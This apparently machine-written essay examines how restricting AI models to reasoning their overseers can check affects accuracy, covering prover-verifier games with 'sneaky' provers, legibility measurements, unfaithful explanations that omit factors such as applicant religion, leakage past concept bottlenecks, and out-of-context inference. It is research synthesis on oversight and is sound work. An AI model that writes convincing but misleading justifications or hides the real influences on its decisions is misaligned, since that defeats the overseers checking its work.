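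The results also depended on the gap in computing power between prover and verifier. Training went about the same when the verifier had anywhere from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. If they are right, explanations will not protect an overseer whose model is far enough ahead of her in ability.

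The 20-point figure may overstate how much accuracy a model has to lose to be legible. The prover used the same text to work out the answer and to present it, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with its thinking. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one network, which may have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy late in each round.

But accuracy alone can also understate the loss from the restriction. Suppose a model answers 60 problems in 100 correctly and the overseer accepts only 50 of those solutions. If the model can act only on solutions she accepts, she gets 50 correct answers. That is 30 fewer than she would get from an unrestricted model with 80% accuracy, although the models' accuracies differ by only 20 points. Grade-school problems also have short, standard solutions, and the loss could be quite different in a subject where even experts struggle to explain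 how they reach their conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but find hard to justify in words.

The method also needs problems with known answers, because without them nobody could tell which solutions to reward in each role. An overseer would most want help with problems whose answers nobody knows. She would be relying on the model to keep writing checkable solutions to those problems, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it would.

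### Solving first and explaining afterwards

If the tax arises because one text has to serve two purposes, a second model could write the explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee at KAIST tested a version of it in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A translator model received the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrote the solution so that a verifier could check it.

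The game is then between the translator and the verifier. In its honest role, the translator must write a convincing solution that keeps the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before. Since the solver no longer changes, pressure to be convincing can't make it worse at mathematics.

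Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, for the solver and the translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two, and tested on 1,024 more. For comparison, they trained a single prover with a method close to the original game.

| Training | GPT-4 family, 2024 | Llama 2 7B, 2026 |
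|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 40% (implied) | 9.6% |
| Correct answers only | about 80% | 57.0% |
| Prover-verifier game | about 60% | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | not tested | 56.9% |

The original game lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 34.7 percentage points, while the translator lowered it by 0.1. Kim and Lee acknowledge that some of this difference may have arisen because the single prover had to write a presentable solution straight away, while the translator could build on the solver's working. Letting the single prover think before writing its solution might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a separate translator. Their version of the original game also differed from OpenAI's in its models, instructions and training algorithm, so the 34.7-point drop is not a second measurement of the loss OpenAI measured.

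The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is not surprising, because it was given that answer in its instructions and told to finish with it. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but the figure measures only whether the final answers match. It doesn't show whether the translated steps resemble the solver's.

Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether a person could check them faster or more accurately than the solver's own text, or would notice when they were wrong. In one of their examples, a reader who followed only the written steps might well prefer the wrong solution. The problem says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. After eight rounds, the honest translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gave the correct answer, 168, without showing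 the step that adds 42 and 126. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the wrong answer, 126.

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and in those cases the honest translator also had to present a wrong answer as clearly as it could. The overseer is safe only if she or her verifier rejects these solutions, and Kim and Lee's accuracy figures don't measure how often that happens. The translator prevents almost all the loss of correct answers, but nobody has shown that it meets the explanation standard.

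### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

Both versions of the game train models to be legible. Most developers don't do this, so knowing how legible ordinary models are is also useful. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 12 models whose reasoning is openly available, including GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and several from the Qwen and Gemma families. They left out the leading commercial models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

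Their method gives a weak model the beginning of a strong model's reasoning and lets it continue. If the strong model has spelled out its steps, the weak one should be able to finish the problem. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer and cut it off after three sentences, six sentences, and so on to the end. They recorded how often the weak model then answered correctly and averaged this over the whole length of the reasoning. They call the average first-order transfer utility.

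For example, suppose a weak model answers correctly 30% of the time after reading a quarter of the reasoning, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, for an average of 60%. If another model's reasoning gives 20%, 20%, 20% and 90%, the average is 37.5%. The weak model does equally well in the end, but the second piece of reasoning gives it little help until the last quarter.

The researchers applied this to 84,396 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. They mostly agreed on which strong models were easiest to use. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers ignored everything after the correct answer first appeared in the reasoning, so the weak models were not simply copying answers.

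More accurate models tended to produce less usable reasoning, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39 (−1 would mean that they always did). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and came 11th out of 12 for usable reasoning. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy behind the two GPT-OSS models, came 1st and 3rd. The correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the 12 overall ranks alone.

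Length was a better guide, as longer reasoning correlated with higher transfer utility (+0.68). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length and often repeated themselves, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote concisely. Developers who train models to reason briefly may therefore make their reasoning harder for a weaker judge to follow. Still, the 12 models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so comparing them cannot show how much accuracy a model would lose if its developers made it more legible.

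Roytburg and colleagues then had the weak models judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct, which is closer to what an overseer does. Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the mathematics problems itself, but it reached a balanced accuracy of 87% when distinguishing correct reasoning from reasoning in which the researchers had planted errors. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect reasoning, so guessing gives 50%.) This supports the main premise of the explanation standard, that a judge can check work she could not have produced. Llama-3.2-1B did no better than guessing, so the judge does need a certain level of ability.

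In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini also raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, and Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy was only 57% on planted errors and 54% on natural ones. The researchers suggest that it lacked the facts it needed. A judge can redo a calculation from what is on the page, but she needs outside knowledge to tell whether a claim about a chemical is true. Similarly, if the model in the codeine case cites a record from another clinic, the doctor has to look at the record, however clear the model's explanation is.

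These tests also involved no people, and a text that helps a small model finish a problem may not help a person find a mistake. A busy doctor might prefer one clear page to the thousands of words that helped Phi-3-Mini most.

### A justification and the actual reason

All these experiments evaluate the text of a solution, not whether the model reached its answer in the way the text describes. Kirchner and colleagues did not intend to test the latter. Their notion of legibility concerns whether a solution is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". The difference is clearest with the translator, where one model finds the answer and another writes the explanation.

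In mathematics, checking the solution is usually enough. If every step of a proof follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, even if the prover first guessed it. The reader needs to check that the theorem is the one she wanted, but she doesn't need to know anything about the prover.

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to write proofs and rewarded it with scores from a trained proof checker. The checker had learned to match experts' scores, so it too could be right for bad reasons, giving a flawed proof the right low score but inventing the flaws it listed. The researchers had to train another model to confirm that the reported flaws existed.

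The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The results suggest that a model can be very strong at mathematics even when it is required to write rigorous proofs. They do not measure a legibility tax, because the team did not compare the model with a matching one trained only for correct answers. They also provide little evidence about weaker judges, because the same model wrote and checked the proofs in the final tests.

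A judge may not need to read the whole argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies when someone can accept a claim from checks alone, without access to the model's internal state. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model responds. Suppose each check would expose a false claim at least half the time, independently of the others. A false claim then has at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of surviving five checks. If the judge wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks, a true claim passes all five about 90% of the time. More checks would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

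Some mathematical claims allow checks with a known error rate, but a request for clarification has no such rate, and neither does a doctor's feeling that an explanation makes sense. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models helped people work faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

Advice differs from a proof in two relevant ways. A valid proof stays valid whatever else is true, but a good argument for a drug can fail because it omits a fact, such as a risk to the kidneys. Also, a theorem is either proved or not, but several recommendations can be defensible, so a justification may show that one is acceptable without explaining why the model chose it over the others.

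Suppose three painkillers would avoid the blocked enzyme in the codeine case, CYP2D6. The model recommends one of them and explains, truthfully, that it does not depend on that enzyme. The doctor checks this and approves. But the explanation applies equally well to the other two drugs, so if the model chose this one because its training text was full of the manufacturer's marketing, the doctor would find no error in the explanation. Across 300 such patients, the model might recommend the same brand 280 times, with a sound justification each time. Its preference for the manufacturer is a conclusion that affected its recommendations and that the doctor never saw, so the model broke the restriction even though every recommendation passed her check.

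In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in seven language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one feature of an application at a time, such as the applicant's religion, and looked for features that shifted the decisions but that the models seldom cited as reasons.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It did not cite religion in either case. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either explanation alone could have checked the ratio and found the argument reasonable.

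A single pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The evidence comes from all 2,500 applications, in which the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic influence on a decision, fair or unfair, and they do not claim that the model was deliberately hiding anything. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, the loan officer approves a decision without knowing one of the things that influenced it.

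An overseer can therefore learn things by comparing many decisions that she can't learn by reading explanations one at a time. But a person or another AI system has to think of the feature to vary, so an influence that nobody suspects will go untested. The result also describes a tendency across many cases, so a doctor can't use it to find out why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

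She could ask the model to justify its choice over each alternative, not only over codeine. If another painkiller is cheaper or safer for this patient, the model must then give a reason for rejecting it that she can check. This limits the influence of hidden preferences to cases where the options are about equally good. In those cases the patient loses little, but the manufacturer may still gain a great deal from 280 prescriptions.

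## Experiments that restrict what happens inside the network

A doctor who checks a model's explanations can miss the model's preference for one manufacturer, because the preference influences its choice without appearing in the text. A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to exclude such influences by building the network so that its decision can depend only on reasons people have approved. The network first predicts a list of concepts named by people, then must decide from those predictions alone.

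### Deciding from a list

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design as f(g(x)). The first stage, g, turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into a value for each concept. The second stage, f, turns these values into a decision and never receives the X-ray.

Suppose g rates the narrowing of the joint at 2 and bone spurs at 1. The second stage computes 0.9 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs and classifies the arthritis as severe if the result is at least 2. Here the result is 2.4, so the model predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist who recognises the supposed spur as a flaw in the image can set the spur rating to 0. The result then drops to 1.8, and the model no longer classifies the arthritis as severe.

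A bottleneck is stricter than the explanation standard because it excludes everything that isn't on the list. The explanation standard would let the model use a new sign of arthritis if the radiologist could follow why it matters. In one respect, though, a bottleneck is looser than the imitation standard, because f can learn to weigh the concepts in a way no radiologist would have thought of.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. The first had 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the second had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising the error in the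 final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

| Training | Birds: species correct | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points and did not increase the error on knees. Radiologists use these ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list contains nearly everything the grade depends on, but no such list defines a bird species.

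The bottleneck also had benefits. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint model misidentified 48.2%. Backgrounds were a less useful shortcut for the bottleneck model because many species share each concept.

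### How information gets past the list

These losses look small partly because the second stage can use more than the named concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts shouldn't help. But g outputs probabilities, and it could learn to give a cat 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail, and a dog the reverse. A person would read both pairs as "fur, tail", but the second stage can tell the animals apart by checking which number is larger.

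Researchers call this leakage. The model formally satisfies the restriction, since f receives only concept values, but its output depends on information that is not on the list of concepts.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) demonstrated leakage by cutting the knee model's list of ten concepts to one. If the bottleneck worked, the error should have risen sharply. A model that received the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so they were getting most of their information about the grade from something other than the concept.

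Joint training rewards g for helping f, so it gives the network an incentive to leak. Sequential training removes this incentive, and in the knee test it mostly removed the advantage too. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even without the incentive. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, on pictures that included neither. They then froze it and trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones from its two output probabilities. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the second stage should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

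The probabilities were informative because they depend on how closely a picture resembles a 4 or a 5. For example, a 9 might look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second stage can learn what such differences imply. Filan worried about the same kind of accidental leak in MONA's loan experiment, where the first step had no incentive to pass on the applicant's nationality.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage formally. Task leakage occurs when the network's representation of a concept contains more information about the final answer Y than the concept's true value does, i.e. when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). In the digit test, the true values contain 0 bits of information about whether a digit is odd, so a second stage that is right 69% of the time must be getting at least 0.1 bits from the two probabilities. A concept's representation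 can also contain extra information about another concept.

In practice, researchers can only estimate these amounts, because a network may represent each concept by a long string of numbers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) develops an estimate that tracked leakage well in artificial data. The results on other data were only preliminary, and the estimate's stability depended on the type of classifier used to compute it.

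Leakage makes correction unreliable. If a radiologist changes the value for spurs from 0.93 to 1, she also deletes whatever else the network had encoded in 0.93. Havasi and colleagues found that jointly trained models quickly became less accurate as people supplied the true concept values, although the corrections should have helped.

### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to give the second stage only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test with concepts unrelated to the labels. Accuracy was high when the second stage received probabilities but fell to about 50%, as it should, with yes-or-no values.

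On the birds, Havasi and colleagues' best leaky model identified species with 82.7% accuracy, while a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts reached 79.5%. They suspected that part of this gap arose because the first stage predicted each concept separately and so could not learn that, say, fur and scales never occur together. When the first stage instead predicted the concepts one after another, taking the earlier predictions into account, accuracy rose to 81.7%, but training took about five times as long as for the leaky model. The new model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of photographs. One leaky model did so for only 0.1%, yet it identified species with 82.1% accuracy.

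On these figures, the restriction lowers accuracy by one percentage point. However, in the standard bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", including one whose wings are out of sight. A network can therefore recognise the crow first, by any means, and then fill in the list of concepts from what is typical of crows. Limiting the concepts to yes-or-no values doesn't prevent this, because eight such values are enough to distinguish 200 species (2⁸ = 256), and the list has 112.

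*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of this was happening on CUB, the bird dataset. It compared the species-wide labels with the original annotations, in which a person had recorded what was visible in each photograph. The two agreed 82% of the time, so a network that reported only what was visible would match the species-wide labels about that often. A standard bottleneck model matched them 95% of the time.

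The researchers then gave several classifiers the original annotations but no photographs. The best of them identified 37.5% of species. Bottleneck models given the photographs identified 72.6% when trained on species-wide labels and 58.2% when trained on the original annotations.

To find where the extra accuracy came from, Saralajew and colleagues built a network that scored each concept using only a single patch of the photograph, 33 pixels square. A linear classifier that received only the concept scores identified species with 43% accuracy, down from 72% when the network received the whole photograph. Training the patch network jointly with the species task raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

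The restriction lowers the accuracy of bird models by 1 to 29 percentage points, depending on the test. The 1-point loss comes from a model that may report "black wings" because it has recognised a crow. The model that lost 29 points has to find its evidence in a small patch, which probably overstates the loss because a small patch can hide a bird's shape or the pattern of its plumage. The 37.5% is not a firm limit either, because only one paid worker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no labels leave out gradations a network can detect.

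A list also leaves out what people know but can't put into words. The restriction would let a model use anything an experienced birdwatcher understands, while a bottleneck limits it to the 112 attributes on the list.

Even the patch network often used the wrong part of the bird. When it learned from species-wide labels, the patch behind a head concept was close to the right part 80% of the time, but the patch behind a body concept was close only 18% of the time. The head is the best clue to the species, so the network also used it to predict the colour of the wings and tail. Learning from the original annotations narrowed the gap between the head (59%) and the body (46%), but the tail reached only 8%.

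A popular variant, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers but shows the user a single score for it. In images of birds, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

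### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model trained to avoid leakage, with only 22 bird concepts, identified 47.6% of species. Another model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%, and predicted the named concepts about as well as the first.

The leakage was benign in that people could still correct the model. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga repeatedly replaced the predicted concepts with their true values and penalised the model if it then got the species wrong. This encouraged the model to use each named value only for the concept it named and to put everything else in the other 500 values. For each species, about 4.3 of the model's five most heavily weighted values matched those of the non-leaky model, compared with about 4.5 between two non-leaky models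 with different random starting points.

This is a good argument for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections. The 500 unnamed values are still a problem for the restriction, because they account for a gain of 26 percentage points and the overseer cannot tell what they represent, which might be the shape of the beak or the background. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the danger that leakage lets a model rely on accidental patterns, but regards it as a general problem with neural networks.

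Havasi and colleagues also added unnamed values, but let the user choose whether the model uses them for a given prediction. Their model was as accurate as the leaky one when it used the unnamed values, and performed like a model with only the named concepts when it didn't. An overseer could use such a switch to measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy on her own task before deciding whether to impose it, provided the named values do not leak as well.

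### Longer lists and language models

Writing the list of concepts and labeling the training data takes so much expert work that it has limited the use of these models, according to Li and Huai (2026) in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*. Some researchers have a language model supply the concepts instead, and Li and Huai propose a way to allow for errors in its labels. The overseer then relies on another AI system to identify what each picture contains, which is closer to the assisted standard.

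A language model needs a far longer list of concepts than a bird classifier, because its next sentence could be about anything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than a hundred thousand concepts, whose developers hope to reach millions. Its bottleneck sums the contributions of the separate concepts, which should make it easier to see what each one contributed. Earlier designs of this kind were much smaller. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that the list doesn't cover. It was still unclear how well a related design, in which the network has to build its internal states from a limited set of codes, would work in larger models.

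A longer list should reduce this loss, but it may also make leakage easier. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grew with the number of concepts, even when the concepts were random and meaningless. Saralajew and colleagues could check their 112 concepts only because other people had already marked the parts of every bird, and nobody could check a hundred thousand that way.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes replacing the list's fixed vocabulary with ordinary language. One stage writes a caption, and the other classifies the picture from the caption alone. The two stages are independent, so nothing in the design pushes the first to encode the answer in its wording. A caption can still contain accidental clues, as the probabilities in the digit test did.

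The bird and knee experiments took place under favourable conditions. The researchers knew which concepts mattered and had the right answer to every case, and the networks made one decision at a time. Leakage occurred anyway, which is good evidence that limiting the form of a network's internal signals does not by itself limit the information they carry. The accuracy figures, however, don't apply to more general models. Researchers can list the concepts needed to grade knees, but nobody could write such a list for a model that drafts contracts, repairs software and advises doctors, so restricting that model could reduce its accuracy by much more or much less.

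### Conclusions found in no document

A developer who can't control which conclusions a network forms internally could try to prevent a particular one by deleting it from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that its training documents only hint at.

Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short statements about places with invented names, such as the distance from "City 50337", which stood for Paris, to Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one, so no single distance was enough to identify it. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning. On average over five cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time.

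They designed four other tasks on the same principle:

| Task | What the documents contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it was | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased the coin was | 22 of 24 models distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% one |
| Functions | Pairs of numbers | The rule, such as x + 14 | Could define most of the simple rules |
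| Mixture of functions | Pairs from two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

In the parity task, for example, one document might show that X1 + X2 is odd, another that X2 + X3 is even, and a third that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. No document reveals any of the values on its own, but the first and third together show that X3 is 0. It then follows from the second that X2 is 0, and from the first that X1 is 1.

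The models seem to have drawn these conclusions during training. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when it was given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. An overseer who read everything the trained model wrote would see the answer "Paris" but no steps leading to it.

The models were less successful at combining two things they had inferred. They could often pick out a typical food of City 50337, which requires combining one inferred fact with ordinary knowledge about France. But when they had to apply two inferred rules in sequence, they beat the baseline by only 6%. This fits the earlier finding that models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts.

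GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues still thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because those inferences would be much more complex. They had also built their datasets around the hidden facts, whereas real training data contain much that is irrelevant. But real data are also more varied, which might help models make the inferences.

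Later research has extended the finding to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. It also cites 2025 work in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to show, although the training examples did not describe it. Nobody seems to have published results on the five original tasks for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much more reliable this ability has become.

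Deleting a conclusion from the training data is not enough to stop a model from reaching it if the evidence remains. Suppose a hospital removes every sentence saying that codeine works poorly with paroxetine. The model can still work out the interaction from separate facts about the two drugs. If the hospital deletes those facts too, thousands of patient records may remain in which people taking both drugs reported more pain. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling a coin with a 70% bias from one with an 80% bias, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. If a conclusion needed about as many records and the data contained 10,000, a filter that caught 98% of them would still leave 200.

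Medical facts are so closely connected that a filter strict enough to remove all the evidence would also remove much of what the model needs for other prescriptions. The model can encounter the deleted facts again during use, for example in a patient's notes or an article it looks up.

Deletion also fits the restriction poorly, because the restriction depends on who is overseeing the model. The same model would be allowed to use the drug interaction when it works for a pharmacist but not when it works for the tired doctor, and the hospital has to choose the training data before it knows which of them will be on duty.

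## What working systems show

Most of the experiments so far used small models on tasks that researchers built to test one method. Systems built to perform a task well give a better idea of what a model can gain from conclusions its overseer would not have reached. Board games are the clearest cases because the rules define what counts as a win.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by imitating people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo's developers trained one network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position, and a search used both networks to look ahead.

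In the second game, Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played move 37. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the move looked like a blunder to top players, but Filan, who follows computer Go, describes a milder reaction. When Lee came back, he thought hard about the move and did not act as if it were a mistake. The commentators called it unusual and seemed to understand the idea behind it, although they could not see why it should be the best move. AlphaGo won the game, and today's stronger Go programs also rate the move as correct. They do not rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves as correct, so a rule against strange moves would have blocked move 37 but also prevented some errors.

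The imitation standard would have ruled out move 37, because human players would not have played it. The foresight standard might have ruled it out too, because this kind of training favours moves the overseer rates above the alternatives, even if she finds the others acceptable. If she gives move 37 a 50% chance of winning and a familiar move 55%, training favours the familiar move. Filan thinks a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional, would have rated move 37 low, while a top professional of the time might have rated it highly. Lindner suggested to him that a team of experts could debate such a move before rating it.

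Move 37 would probably pass the explanation standard, since experts could soon make sense of it. Filan says some opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder to accept. Such a move looks bad to a player because there seems to be an easy reply. The program answers that reply with a move she hadn't considered, and after this happens two or three times, she sees that her replies were weaker than she thought. Ten moves are often enough to show this, in a game that typically lasts about 200, so the explanation is a short sequence that she can check on the board.

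### Learning without human games

The following year, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search uses the network to look ahead and produces its own move probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves. The program plays itself using these, and training then adjusts the network to minimise

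(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term makes the forecast more accurate, the second moves the network's choices towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. No term depends on what a person would play or approve.

To measure the effect of this freedom, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did. At first it also played better, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

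Of the evidence from working systems, this comparison comes closest to directly measuring how much performance is lost under the imitation standard, because the two networks had the same design and one learned only from human moves. It probably overstates the loss a little, because a network that predicts human moves also learns to predict human mistakes, whereas the restriction would let it play the best move its overseers could have found.

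After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero played a tournament against earlier programs. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat the European champion, 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
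| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, plus human data and hand-designed features. It won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. A program can therefore start from human knowledge and still become far stronger than any human, but it would lose much of that strength if it were limited to what humans know.

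Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play was already known to people. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and ideas such as territory and influence, before coming to favor corner sequences that nobody had known. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports something similar for a related program that learned chess from self-play. Researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although its training included no human games. This is mildly encouraging about ontology mismatch, in which a model's concepts don't correspond to people's. But the program and the people were working with the same board and pieces, and a model that predicts events in the world can describe them in many more ways.

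### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The restriction will exclude less of what a system knows if people can learn it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn concepts from AlphaZero.

They first had to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search compares its preferred line of play with worse ones. The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the preferred line. They represented each candidate concept as a vector v and required that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the preferred line and a worse one, respectively. Among the vectors that met this condition,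 they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave out anything irrelevant.

They then removed candidates that could not be taught or were not new. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To test for novelty, they checked whether AlphaZero's games accounted for the vector better than human games did. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

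Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
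| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it appears to waste a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose the game. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

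The imitation standard would have required AlphaZero to abandon this plan, while the explanation standard would have allowed it after a short demonstration. The scores may underestimate how much the grandmasters could follow, since finding a move is harder than checking one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles but chose another.

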